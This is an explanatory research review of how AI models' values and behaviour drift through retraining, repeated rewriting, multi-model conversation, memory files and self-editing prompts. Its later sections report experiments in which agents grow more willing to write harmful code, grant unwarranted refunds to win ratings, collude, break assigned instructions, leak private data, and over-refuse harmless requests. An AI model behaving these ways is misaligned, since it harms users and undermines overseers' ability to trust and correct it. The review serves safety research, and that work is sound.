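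Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, studied what happens to behaviour that the reward ignores. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model writes out its reasoning and then gives an answer that software can check, and only the answer earns a reward. Language drift here means that the model's text moves away from human language, measured by the drop in the probability the model assigns to text that people would write.

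Sullivan and Koller proved that language drift has a finite limit under supervised fine-tuning but none under reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A model trained to imitate examples gets worse at imitating them if it keeps drifting, but a model rewarded only for correct answers can write anything before its answer, as long as the answer is right. They stress that RLVR permits drift but doesn't by itself cause it. Their measure also counts some harmless changes as drift. People sometimes give wrong answers, so a model that becomes certain of the right one also drifts without limit from human language by this measure.

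Researchers tested three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems. They trained each model five times with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) and five times with supervised fine-tuning, then checked how well other models could predict the answer from part of the reasoning. RLVR made the Llama and Gemma models' reasoning harder to follow than supervised fine-tuning did. It made almost no difference for Qwen, which could already solve many of the problems and mostly had to learn to stop after answering. Llama and Gemma models from different RLVR runs were also worse at following each other's reasoning, which suggests that each run had drifted in a different direction.

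A reward can therefore cause directed change in what it measures and, at the same time, something closer to a random walk in what it leaves out. But neither study shows this for values in deployed systems. *Value Drifts* measures stated values over a single course of training, and Sullivan and Koller measure how readable a model's reasoning is. Neither study measures what a model does when considerations conflict.

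### Whether selection protects values

Selection may make value drift less likely, because users complain about bad changes and developers reverse them. If users preferred candour 55 percent of the time, flattery would disappear under the same formula. Flattery would also stop spreading if reviewers discarded just one in ten of the flattering replies that users kept, as long as they didn't discard candid replies at the same rate.

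In a related argument, Riis says that if people publish whatever a model is likely to write, the public record gradually loses any patterns that span more text than the model can take into account. If people select for quality or correctness, some of those patterns can persist indefinitely, but the record then keeps polished results and loses the failed attempts that led to them. An agent's memory could similarly keep the final decision about a difficult customer and lose the considerations that made the case difficult.

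Selection can protect a value that few users share. Suppose 5 percent of the travel assistant's customers need wheelchair access and always choose the reply that asks about it. If everyone else is indifferent, that reply wins 52.5 percent of the time and the question spreads. But if everyone else finds the question slightly annoying and chooses the other reply 53 percent of the time, the reply that asks wins just under half the time and the question gradually disappears.

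The protection works only for changes that people can see and choose to reward or reject. Cursor's staff noticed when Composer began asking too many questions, and OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o in 2025 after users complained about its flattery. Those changes were large enough to notice, but in the flattery example, the first generation raises the share of flattering replies only from 10 to 10.9 percent. If a developer asked the old and new versions 1,000 questions each, the measured difference would have a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points from chance alone, so the test would usually miss a change this small.

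Some changes are hard to detect even when they are large. Reviewers may easily spot a reply that calls a weak business plan brilliant but miss one that praises the plan's real strengths and omits its fatal flaw. If they discard only the first kind and users like both, the second kind will spread. Similarly, a customer of the travel assistant may be happy with a booking because they never saw the cheaper flight. Their satisfaction then rewards the assistant for choosing the flight that pays a commission.

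## Telephone-game experiments with language models

In a telephone game, the model's weights stay fixed and only the text changes, whereas retraining and rewards change the weights. If many chains change in the same direction, the cause must be something constant across them, such as the model's existing tendencies or the instruction it receives. The method comes from research on people, and researchers in that field have long argued about how well it matches real communication.

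### Chains of people

Researchers usually trace the method to Bartlett's 1932 experiments, although Tamotsu Shibutani's encyclopedia article *Rumor* reports that William Stern ran similar studies in 1902. In 1947, Gordon Allport and Leo Postman wrote that a report passed along such a chain gets shorter, keeps only a few of its details and comes to fit what the participants already assume. One would expect the last of these changes from Griffiths and Kalish's theorem about priors.

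Chains of people can also drift at random. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution* (Derex, Edmiston and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which each participant resized a picture of a handaxe to match the previous participant's version. People can't see very small size differences, so each copy was slightly off. The sizes became more varied along the chains, in line with random errors of up to about 3.4 percent per copy. If every error in that range is equally likely, the sizes would have a standard deviation of about 14 percent after 50 generations, while their average stayed the same.

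In the experiments that Derex and colleagues review, when people retold stories, they preferentially passed on negative information, social information and details that fit stereotypes. The first few generations can be misleading, though. *How can you capture cultural dynamics?* (2014) describes a chain in which people in the first two generations still reproduced details that contradicted gender stereotypes, and the bias became visible only later.

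A few of these experiments come close to studying values. In *Norms emerge through iterated learning* (2025), the first participant read about imaginary creatures and a danger, such as purple berries that are poisonous to one of two groups. The study reports that new norms can emerge over four generations of retelling. An agent's notes could change in the same way. For example, "this customer was in a hurry on Tuesday" could eventually become "don't ask this customer questions".

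### How realistic the chains are

Rumours outside the laboratory sometimes become much less distorted than these experiments suggest. Shibutani cites Theodore Caplow's study of American soldiers in the South Pacific during the Second World War, in which many reports became more accurate as they spread. Soldiers in danger tried to check what they heard, dropped details that officials denied, and stopped listening to people who had proved unreliable. *A field experiment on rumor transmission and distortion* (Schachter and Burdick, 1955) reports no sign of distortion in a rumour that the researchers planted in a girls' school after the principal had removed four students from class.

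One likely reason is that people outside the laboratory can often check the source and have a reason to care about accuracy. In *It happened to a friend of a friend*, Altay, Claidière and Mercier (2020) point out that people tend to name the source of accurate rumours. If John says that Mary will lose her job, his colleagues can judge whether he would know, and they can blame him if he is wrong. False rumours more often come from "a friend of a friend", whom nobody can question.

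A laboratory chain also has only one path, so a detail that one person forgets is lost. Derex and colleagues accept this criticism but argue that a simple design makes it easier to isolate causes. They cite an experiment in which people passed on stories better after learning once from each of two sources than twice from the same one. Alorić, Garcia-Bernardo and colleagues (2018), in *Collective information processing in human rumor spreading networks*, suspect that such extra paths largely explain why real rumours fare better than laboratory ones, but their experiment was too small to confirm this.

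Extra paths make a claim more stable but not necessarily more accurate. Altay and colleagues used their participants' retellings to simulate how the source people give for a rumour changes as it spreads. With a single path, most people ended up attributing the rumour to "a friend". When people heard it from several others, they could keep attributing it to a credible friend of a friend, such as a friend's father in the police. This attribution was stable but false, because each retelling adds a person to the true chain.

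Participants in a telephone-game chain usually have to pass something on, rather than choose whether to share it. Acerbi (2022), in *From Storytelling to Facebook*, compared retelling a story with deciding whether to share it. People retold both negative and threatening stories more fully than neutral ones, but only the negative stories had an advantage in sharing. An agent that rewrites its notes is retelling them, while one that picks which notes to keep is closer to sharing, so the two agents could favour different content.

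A model in a telephone chain can't get clarification from the previous model and faces no consequences for errors. A deployed agent may have more ways to correct errors. The travel assistant could look up an original booking, and a customer could contradict a false note. But several copies of the assistant wouldn't provide the same protection as several people, because copies of one model probably tend to make the same mistakes.

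### Fifty generations of rewriting

Derex and colleagues report that language models share many of the human biases when they summarise the same stories. Perez and colleagues studied where such biases lead after many rounds, using six models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini, two sizes of Llama 3, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. Each chain used one of three instructions: rephrase the text without changing its meaning, write a new text inspired by it, or continue it.

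They chose 20 human-written texts that varied widely in toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length, and ran five chains from each text for every combination of model and instruction. This produced 1,800 chains of 50 generations each, or 90,000 texts.

| Property | How the researchers measured it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | A classifier's estimate, from 0 to 1, that the text is rude or disrespectful | Quickly fell to near 0 |
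| Positivity | A sentiment score from −1 to 1 | Changed little with rephrasing, more with the other instructions |
| Difficulty | The years of schooling a reader needs, estimated from sentence length and hard words | Could survive one generation and still change greatly over many |
| Length | Number of characters | Fell with GPT-3.5 and the smaller Llama, rose with GPT-4o mini and Mixtral |

To look for attractors, Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts a property's value at the end of a chain from its value at the start:

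final value = I + s × initial value

If s is 1, differences between the starting texts persist in full on average, as they would in a random walk. If s is 0, the starting value has no effect on the final value. The attractor's strength is defined as 1 − s, and its position is I/(1 − s), the value that the line predicts will not change.

Suppose that texts with a positivity of 0.8 end at 0.5 on average, and texts with a positivity of −0.4 end at 0.2. The gap shrinks from 1.2 to 0.3, so the slope s is 0.25 and the strength is 0.75. The intercept I is 0.3, which puts the attractor at 0.4. If the pull was constant, the gap halved every 25 generations, so one round of rewriting would have closed less than 3 percent of the gap.

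Every combination of model, instruction and property had an attractor by this definition. This is good evidence against a pure random walk, especially since the chains started from such different texts. As a check, the researchers estimated the attractors from the first ten generations alone and judged by eye that the estimates matched where the chains were after 50 generations.

However, a straight-line fit can identify only one attractor. In some of the Llama chains, positivity split into a higher group and a lower group. Their estimated attractor could fall between the groups, where few texts end up. Repeated rewriting also may not settle on a single version. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, cite an experiment in which repeated paraphrasing ended up alternating between two versions.

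Open-ended instructions produced stronger attractors. Attraction was strongest when models continued the text, weaker when they took inspiration from it, and weakest when they rephrased it. Another experiment varied only how much freedom the instruction allowed and gave the same result. This is partly expected by definition, because a model that continues a text passes on its own continuation and is not told to preserve the earlier text. Still, it suggests that an instruction such as "update your notes as you see fit" would expose a model's tendencies more than "copy these notes and correct the date".

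Raising the temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random, also strengthened the attractors for the smaller Llama model when it rephrased texts or took inspiration from them. The long-run outcome therefore depended less on the starting text. In the handaxe chains, by contrast, larger copying errors would only have spread the sizes further apart.

Developers can shift these attractors without meaning to. Perez and colleagues compared two models before and after they were trained to follow instructions. The trained versions had a stronger attractor for toxicity, and their attractors for difficulty and length had shifted. A test of single replies can miss such differences. In one comparison, Mistral 7B's text was less toxic than the smaller Llama's after one generation but much more toxic after nine.

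### Models in conversation

In a conversation, each reply also becomes the next speaker's input, but the earlier messages remain available. Anthropic described an example in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, the report released with the model. According to Ko and Geiping's summary, more than 90 percent of conversations between two copies of Claude moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude, and then to messages consisting mostly of symbols. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor.

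Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, looked for the same pattern in seven newer or smaller models. Two copies of each model, given no task, exchanged 60 messages starting with "Hello!" Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the seven, also sorted every model's conversations into six phases, and the researchers counted the last two as spiritual bliss.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B usually reached these phases within the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly didn't. The two Claude models differed, so the developer doesn't determine the outcome. The model doesn't fully determine it either. Excluding Haiku, 21 of the 30 conversations reached spiritual bliss, but only 20 of the 30 were with the four models that usually reached it, so at least one conversation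 with Grok or GPT-4.1 nano did too.

All these conversations had the same opening and open-ended instructions. Their similar endings show that random differences along the way don't matter much, but not that conversations from different starting points would converge. Ko and Geiping varied the start more by having models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. Some debates were between copies of one model, and others were between different models.

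When a model debated itself, its final messages tended to resemble each other across topics and to differ from those of other models. Ko and Geiping support this with a separation score and interpret values above 1 as showing distinct clusters. But the score would be above 1 for any data, because it divides the average squared distance between two models' final messages by the spread of the first model's messages, and that distance always includes the spread. Two identical clusters would score 2, and four of the eight models scored lower.

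The paths of the debates are better evidence. They began close together and separated by model over time. This also happened when neither speaker had a side to defend, and repeated runs ended in similar regions. Each model also had recognisable habits. Claude Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, and Grok disagreed the most.

When different models debated each other, their final messages were on average 24 percent closer together than when each debated itself. Claude Haiku moved about 27 percent of the way towards its partners' usual endpoints, while GPT-4.1 nano moved about 67 percent. Some of this movement could be ordinary variation, because a model that debated itself again wouldn't end in exactly the same place. Changes in the models' habits are clearer evidence of influence. Partners of Claude Haiku commented on the conversation more than they did when debating themselves,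 and partners of GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 became more flattering.

### What changes besides style

Ko and Geiping also had the models state their position on the topic after every turn. Without assigned sides, each model settled at its own level of support and did not keep moving towards an extreme. With assigned sides, Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to become more neutral, while Grok kept a strongly supportive position. Some GPT models that began as opponents became more supportive. So models that converge on the same style don't necessarily converge on the same stated opinions.

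Lopez-Sola and colleagues tested for a deeper change by giving models a survey or a safety test right after their conversations. The models described the world as better and safer than they had before, and more often agreed that morality is relative. They also responded safely to more of the harmful requests. This last result comes close to meeting the definition of value drift, because harmful requests create a conflict between being helpful and avoiding harm, and the test measures the model's behavior.

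It's unclear how much spiritual bliss contributed to the gains. They were larger after conversations that reached it, but those conversations came mostly from different models than the rest, which may explain the difference. For DeepSeek, even a conversation about arithmetic made harmful requests less likely to succeed. Grok refused about six times as many harmless requests after talking to itself, whether or not the conversation had become spiritual.

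The models also had the whole conversation in context during these tests, and their weights did not change. Like those of Perez and colleagues, these experiments show what a model already tends to do when it is repeatedly given its own text, not that it learns new values. That tendency can have a lasting effect on a deployed system only if something carries the text into later sessions.

### When a memory file becomes a telephone chain

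A memory file can work like a telephone chain, but it doesn't always. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) shows that much depends on what the model reads when it writes a new note. Liu built 56 small text games with hidden rules that an agent could learn only by playing. Each game allowed eight attempts, each from a different starting situation. In the basic chain, a new agent made each attempt with only a 300-character note from the previous agent.

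The table gives GPT-6.1 Sol's average scores in the last four attempts. It covers the ten games in which the model lost the most by relying on notes.

| What the agent receives | What the writer of the note can read | Score out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A 300-character note | The previous note and the latest attempt | 1.65 |
| A 300-character note | The same, plus records of all earlier attempts | 3.47 |
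| Records of all earlier attempts | No note needed | 4.29 |
| Its own full history, as one continuing agent | No note needed | 4.24 |

In the ten worst games, about 70 percent of the loss came from writing each summary from the previous one. A single summary caused some loss, and changing the agent caused none. Choosing the worst games exaggerates the problem, but over all 56 games, access to the records recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 points lost. Asking the writer to revise the old note, or to list what it had confirmed and ruled out, hardly helped. For the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra, repeated summarising accounted for only 40 percent of the loss on its ten worst games.

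Even the basic chains kept improving on average, because every attempt supplied new evidence about the rules. If one of GPT-6.1 Sol's notes stated a rule correctly, the next note did too 89 percent of the time. If a note lacked a rule, the next note included it 14 percent of the time. The notes ended up with about half of the rules, which is roughly the level at which rules are lost as often as they are gained.

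A consideration that never comes up again has no such second chance. At 89 percent retention per rewrite, it would have about a 50 percent chance of surviving six rewrites and a 10 percent chance of surviving 20. The retention rate comes from very short notes about games, so a longer memory file may retain considerations much better.

Errors can also persist. When one of GPT-6.1 Sol's notes stated a rule wrongly, the next note repeated the mistake 60 percent of the time and corrected it only 16 percent of the time, even though playing the game could expose it. Wrong statements were rare in Liu's experiment. They might be harder to notice in a memory file about a customer's priorities, because a booking can go through even if the assistant has misunderstood what the customer cares about.

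A memory file is therefore most like a telephone chain when a model repeatedly rewrites it from the previous version, without the original records and without tasks that reveal mistakes. The similarity is weakest when the system stores notes word for word, or keeps the transcripts and rereads them for each new summary. Anthropic's dreaming can fall in between because it reads original transcripts, but if a developer supplies only recent ones, information about older sessions comes only from the existing notes.

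When each version of a file is rewritten from the last, even an attractor in tone could affect what the system does. Suppose a customer writes that a travel assistant tricked her into an expensive flight and that she is furious. If each rewrite makes the assistant's note about this a little more polite, it might eventually record only that she "prefers to hear about cheaper options". The model's values would be the same, but without a record that it had broken her trust, it might give her next complaint less weight.

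## Experiments with memory, reflection and self-editing

An agent that can rewrite its notes about a customer can often also rewrite its instructions to itself. Several research groups have built such agents and measured their stated values, or how safely they act, as the rewriting continues. The results seem to conflict. Models that described themselves freely mostly kept their stated values, while agents that learned from whatever brought success at a task often became less safe.

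### Six models rewrite their own prompts

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Oleg Stroganov gave six models tools for editing their own system prompts, or standing instructions. Each model started with an empty prompt and went through a loop:

1. It read its current prompt and drafted a new one.
2. It held test conversations with a copy of itself that used the draft.
3. It adopted the draft, discarded it, or declared that no further change would help, which ended the run.
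4. If it adopted the draft, it left a message for the next version, and the loop began again.

Stroganov used three kinds of instruction and ran each combination of model and instruction three times, for 54 runs in total. One instruction set no goal, one asked the model to make itself happier, and one asked it to make itself better in whatever sense it chose. As in a telephone chain, only the text could drift, but this text described the model itself and affected how the model wrote the next version.

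| Model | Runs it chose to end | Drafts it rejected | What its rewriting looked like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 72% | Short prompts, usually finished within three versions |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 68% | Short prompts, sometimes cut drastically |
| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | 18% | New items on a list of good causes |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | 16% | Long prompts, which kept growing when it aimed for happiness |
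| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 9 | 44% | One named persona after another |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 | 4% | New words in the same structure |

Stroganov capped runs at 20 versions but extended one GPT-4o run by hand to see whether it would ever stop. It had not stopped after 101 versions. The prompt mostly stayed between 200 and 300 words, but about 30 percent of its distinct words were new in each version. Version 50, which GPT-4o called a significant improvement, kept the same eight sections but changed "Enhanced" to "Unbounded" and "Innovative" to "Pioneering".

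Stroganov counted only values that were endorsed in a prompt, and found honesty, clarity and curiosity each in at least five of the nine runs for every model. These values were already common in the first versions, so the models didn't arrive at them through repeated revision. No model adopted deception, manipulation or the pursuit of power as a value.

Mentions of individual values still appeared and disappeared. Stroganov searched every version for words related to honesty, helpfulness, safety and uncertainty. In 22 of the 54 runs, at least one of these four groups of words disappeared between one version and the next. The Claude models lost them by shortening their prompts, while GPT-4o and Gemini kept swapping words in and out. Losing the word doesn't necessarily mean losing the value, because a model whose prompt no longer mentions safety still has its safety training.

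### Whether the prompts show an attractor

Stroganov also compared the value words in the final prompts by dividing the number of values that two prompts share by the number that appear in either. If one prompt mentions honesty, curiosity and care, and another mentions honesty, curiosity and playfulness, they share two of four values, an overlap of 0.5. The overlap averaged 0.59 for two prompts by the same model and 0.48 for prompts by different models. When Stroganov shuffled the model labels at random, the same-model average was 0.49, so the difference is real but modest.

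Stroganov considers this evidence of attractors. The final prompts also resembled what each model said about its values when simply asked, without any rewriting, more than they resembled what other models said. (This check left out Gemini, whose original model was no longer available.)

However, all 54 runs began with the same empty prompt, so they can't show that different starting points lead to the same result. The results could just mean that a fixed model describes itself in similar ways each time. A better test would start some runs with a prompt that puts loyalty to the company above honesty, and check whether the model moves honesty back above loyalty.

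In one run, Gemini cycled through recurring personas rather than following a random walk or approaching a fixed point. It was trying to become happier and gave itself names such as the Weaver, the Gardener and the Prism. Each new persona criticised the last. The Gardener, for instance, objected that a tapestry is dead and doesn't grow. The main personas returned every four or five versions, so someone who compared only two versions might have concluded that Gemini had changed completely or not at all, depending on which two they picked.

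### What the rewrites did to the answers

In Stroganov's one test of behaviour, models answered some of their own test questions under an old prompt and under its replacement, then judged which answer was better without knowing which prompt had produced it. They judged each pair in both orders, and Stroganov counted a preference only if it was the same both times.

GPT-4o had no consistent preference in any of its 20 comparisons. GPT-5.1 preferred the answer from the older prompt in 8 of 18 comparisons and the answer from the newer prompt in 3, so rewriting its prompt may have made its answers worse. Claude Opus preferred the newer answer in 7 of 10 comparisons, but in most of those 7 the older prompt was empty.

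The GPT-4o result suggests that 100 rewrites did little to improve the quality of its answers. It is weaker evidence about values, because about 78 percent of the test conversations GPT-4o designed were routine requests and only 4 percent raised a moral difficulty. A judge that always prefers whichever answer comes first would also produce 20 ties, however much the answers differed. Each comparison was between neighbouring versions, so it could miss a small shift that recurred in every version, as Cursor's checks could.

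The instruction did affect how often the prompts mentioned the user. On average, 99 percent of prompts did when models were trying to improve, but only 31 percent did when they were trying to become happier. A model that reads a prompt that doesn't mention the user might also pay less attention to what users need, which would be a change in its values in practice, but Stroganov didn't test for this.

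### Learning from successful work

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested behaviour directly and found a large decline in safety. They built a coding agent on Qwen3-Coder-480B and had it work on software problems for three rounds, distilling its experience into strategies. They then asked it to write harmful programs, with and without those strategies. Using the strategies lowered its refusal rate from 99.4 to 54.4 percent and raised the rate of successful attacks from 0.6 to 20.6 percent.

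The pressure on the agent came from ordinary software tasks, in which refusing presumably never helped, and nobody had rewarded the agent for writing harmful code. The change fits the definition of value drift fairly well.

But the comparison was with an agent that had no memory, so it doesn't show whether the content of the strategies mattered or whether any long passage about coding would have had the same effect. When Shao and colleagues told the agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decisions, the refusal rate recovered only to 66.9 percent.

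In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models memories of preferences such as thrift or impatience, followed by professional tasks to which those preferences didn't apply. The models chose worse settings for their tools 38 to 83 percent of the time, compared with 5 to 12 percent when the memories were neutral. *DRIFTLENS* (2026) similarly reports that stored details about a user changed how models reasoned about open-ended questions, and that this effect could be distinguished from that of irrelevant details. So the content of a memory can matter a lot, though neither experiment followed an agent as its memory grew.

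Shao and colleagues tested a simulated customer service agent built on Qwen2.5-72B. It handled 100 interactions, and they gave it ten test requests after every ten. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it abruptly became much less safe. They found in the logs that shortly before, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings.

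A single customer apparently set off the change. If many copies of the agent each met such a customer at a different time, their average behaviour would decline smoothly even though each copy had changed suddenly. The copies would change at random times but in the same direction, because refunds received higher ratings.

Changes to weights looked more gradual. Shao and colleagues also tested two smaller Qwen models that trained on coding tasks the models had generated themselves. The models' safety trended downwards over 200 training steps, with no obvious trigger.

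### When the payoff changes the direction

*Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) argues that once experience starts to override an agent's training, the change reinforces itself. In one experiment, agents solved mathematics problems either with a coding tool or by reasoning without it. Using the tool deducted 0.7 points from their score, and reasoning without it deducted 0.2. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. If an agent could solve an easy problem either way, it scored half a point more without the tool. On a hard problem, using the tool raised the expected score if it increased the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points.

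Han and colleagues exposed agents to easy problems and then tested them on hard ones, over five rounds. The agents kept a record of their choices and rewards.

| Model | Tool use on hard problems, start → round 5 | Accuracy on hard problems, start → round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 59% → 47% | 33% → 26% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45% → 25% | 55% → 50% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained with DPO to use the tool | 59% → 29% | 62% → 49% |
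| Qwen3-4B, trained with GRPO to use the tool | 57% → 17% | 59% → 45% |

DPO and GRPO, two training methods that reinforce preferred behaviour, both made the model use the tool more at first, but the effect wore off. Tool use fell over several rounds, with no single tipping point in the figures. The experiment compared each model only with itself at the start. A group that practised on hard problems would have shown whether the easy ones caused the decline or whether any long record reduces tool use.

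Calling this a loss of alignment also overstates the result. The agent was still trying to solve the problem but had drawn the wrong lesson from easy examples. Similarly, a doctor who stops ordering a test after seeing many healthy patients may have the same values but worse judgement.

Han and colleagues' second experiment is more informative about direction. Over three rounds, eight copies of Qwen3-8B decided whether to collude and saw what every copy had done and earned. In an example of the rules, colluders gained 20 percent if enough of them took part and lost 20 percent otherwise, while the others neither gained nor lost. Collusion generally increased when two or four colluders were enough, but fell, often almost to zero, when six or eight were needed.

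The same model therefore moved in opposite directions depending on the payoffs. This movement was neither a random walk nor a pull toward an attractor that belongs to the model alone. One could say the attractor belongs to the model and its environment together, but then a developer who tested the model with one set of payoffs couldn't assume the same outcome with another.

The effects of training didn't always fade either. In a bargaining game, some agents had instructions to push a number up and others to push it down. Copies of Qwen3-4B without special training increasingly broke these instructions over six rounds, but copies trained to follow them still did so most of the time. Han and colleagues' conclusion that current training offers only limited protection fits their other two experiments better than this one.

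### How much of the harm comes from self-editing

*SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) paired each self-editing agent with one that couldn't edit itself. The agents were personal assistants with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records. They ran on Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 or GPT 5.6 Luna.

Each self-editing agent completed a series of five tasks and could revise its instructions, memory procedures or tools, depending on the series. It got feedback on whether it had completed a task, but not whether it had done so safely. Das and colleagues then turned off self-editing and gave both agents five safety tests. For example, a medical detail that an assistant rightly used to prepare for an appointment might be inappropriate in a reply to an employer. One agent had written a tool that removed private details only if asked, when it should have removed them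 by default.

The self-editing agents failed 316 of 720 tests, and their partners failed none. But the partners failed none because of how Das and colleagues chose the tests. They started with tests that an agent without self-editing had passed, then revised the wording up to five times, looking for a version that the self-editing agent failed and its partner passed.

Across all the versions tried, the self-editing agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 tests, or 32 percent, and their partners failed 833, or 24 percent. In 514 cases only the self-editing agent failed, and in 242 only its partner did. This suggests that self-editing raised the failure rate by about 8 percentage points, not 44. Even the 8-point figure comes from a search for failures, so it doesn't estimate how often an ordinary user would see one.

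The self-editing agents' greater competence may also explain some of the difference. They completed 47 percent of the final tests, compared with 36 percent for their partners. An assistant that gets further with a task has more chances to send private information to the wrong person.

### Restoring an old self-description

If an agent changes for the worse, a developer might restore its original instructions. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) tested whether this works when the agent keeps the memories it formed in the meantime. The agent ran on GPT-4.1-mini, and its original self-description called for careful reasoning that acknowledged uncertainty. Tallam replaced this with one that called for quick, decisive answers, then had the agent interact with users who rewarded speed and confidence. The agent decided which of these interactions to remember.

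GPT-4.1 scored the agent's answers to five difficult questions, such as whether to install a security patch when information was incomplete. Higher scores meant a more decisive style.

| Self-description | Memories | Decisive style |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 2.0 |
| Edited | None | 7.0 |
| Edited | From users who wanted speed | 7.0 |
| Original, restored | From users who wanted speed | 5.4 |

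After Tallam restored the original description, which called for caution, the agent kept 3.4 of the 5 points it had gained, or 68 percent. It still behaved much more decisively than at the start.

The result shows that memories can outweigh a self-description, but not that the earlier edit caused the remaining change. The remembered users had asked for speed, and an agent that had never had the edited description might respond to those memories in the same way. Tallam didn't test an agent that met the same users but kept the original description throughout.

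Tallam's follow-up used GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, with ten questions and three runs of each condition. It measured how much each answer differed in meaning from the original agent's answer, instead of using a judge's scores. By this measure, about 80 percent of the change remained after the restoration.

This time, the memories were a fixed set of 50 technical questions and answers unrelated to the edit. The restored agent had only its original description and these 50 items, so nothing from the edited period could have survived. The 80 percent must come from adding unrelated text, ordinary variation between answers, or both. Tallam acknowledges that the follow-up can't separate lasting effects of memory from a general sensitivity to context, and plans a larger experiment with more controls.

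### Why the findings seem to conflict

The studies differ in almost every respect that could affect the result.

| | What the agent carried forward | Source of pressure | Length | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroganov | Its own prompt | An open-ended instruction and its own judgement | Up to 20 versions, once 101 | Values named in the prompt |
| Shao and colleagues | Strategies or past interactions | Success at coding, or customers' ratings | 3 rounds of coding, 100 interactions | Refusals and other safe behaviour |
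| Han and colleagues | A record of choices and rewards | Points or profit | 3 to 6 rounds | Tool use, collusion, obedience to a role |
| Das and colleagues | Instructions, memory procedures or tools | Feedback on completed tasks | 5 tasks | Privacy and other safety failures |
| Tallam | A self-description and notes | An edit by the researcher, then users who wanted speed | One period of use | Decisive style |

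Nothing in Stroganov's loop penalized honesty, so a model could write it into its prompt without losing a customer, a point or a good rating.

The other studies measured actions, so their results don't contradict Stroganov's. The same agent's stated values could stay stable while its safety declines, just as the travel assistant could describe the same priorities while its bookings changed. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) asks a model which of ten values it would encourage when advising a particular person, then has it write the advice, with and without a structured period of reasoning. Researchers could repeat this test after each rewrite to see whether the gap between the stated values and the advice grows.

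The studies also looked at different values, and a model could keep valuing honesty and curiosity while refusing less often. In Stroganov's study, Claude Sonnet did not name safety as a value in any of its nine runs, so a count of embraced values would not show any change in its safety rules.

Two further experiments would help separate these explanations. One would run Stroganov's loop with no goal and test refusals after every version. The other would reward the model for completed tasks and track its prompt and behaviour. If refusals fell only with the reward, the pressure from the reward would be responsible. If they fell in both cases while the prompts still praised honesty, stated values would be a poor guide to behaviour even without that pressure.

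For now, pressure seems the more likely explanation. In Han and colleagues' collusion game, changing the number of colluders needed reversed the direction of change for the same model on the same measure. No comparable result shows a model's behaviour deteriorating when it rewrites its prompt freely, although the tests so far could easily have missed such deterioration.

### Reorganising values under simpler principles

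An agent's values might also change because it thinks about them. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls this reflective goal-formation and predicts that it will happen through a process the AI researcher Richard Ngo has named value systematization. In this process, an agent comes to see its existing values as special cases of simpler, broader ones. Ngo's main example is a person who starts with ordinary moral intuitions and becomes a utilitarian, someone who cares mainly about maximising welfare.

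The argument has roughly four steps:

1. Capable agents need to reflect on how to achieve their goals, which sometimes means asking whether a smaller goal along the way is worth pursuing.
2. Some situations extend this questioning to more basic values. Two values may conflict, an unfamiliar case may have no agreed answer, or the agent may change its mind about something like the nature of consciousness. Developers may also ask for reflection, as Anthropic does in its constitution for Claude.
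3. The agent looks for a principle that resolves the difficulty. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) gives the example of a conflict between honesty and tact, which respect for the other person might settle by explaining when each should come first.
4. An agent with memory saves its conclusion, so later decisions start from the new principle.

The second step is the most disputed. An agent might keep questioning its methods without ever asking why it should follow its instructions, and developers might deliberately build agents that don't ask this. The post acknowledges that several other researchers disagree with its account of what triggers such reflection.

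The travel assistant shows why such a change could be hard to detect. Suppose it has learned to mention cheaper flights, to ask before exceeding a budget and not to push upgrades. It could summarise all three habits as "save the customer money" or as "respect the customer's choices". Both principles fit every past booking, so a test made up of past bookings would show no difference between them. But they lead to different actions when a customer wants to spend her savings on a first-class seat for her father's last trip home. An assistant that follows the first principle tries to talk her out of it, while one that follows the second books the seat.

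This change would have a direction, towards fewer and broader principles, so it wouldn't be a random walk. It wouldn't have to lead to a fixed attractor either, because two copies with the same habits could adopt different principles after meeting different hard cases. Each could then remain stable until a new case reopened the question. The change could be for better or worse. The post notes that systematization can extend moral concern to animals, but that an extreme version of the aim to reduce suffering could justify mass murder.

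Reflection would have an attractor if it led from many different sets of values to the same principles. A related idea in philosophy is reflective equilibrium, which *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) traces to John Rawls. A person reaches it by revising their principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two agree. Two people who have each done this can still disagree with each other, and researchers are still studying when different people's equilibria converge.

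In the closest experimental example, one of Stroganov's runs, Claude Sonnet was trying to become happier. Its prompt grew from 269 words in the first version to 371 in the second. Sonnet then removed permissions, instructions and qualifications until only eight words were left: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." It reasoned that values generate behaviour, so instructions for applying them were unnecessary.

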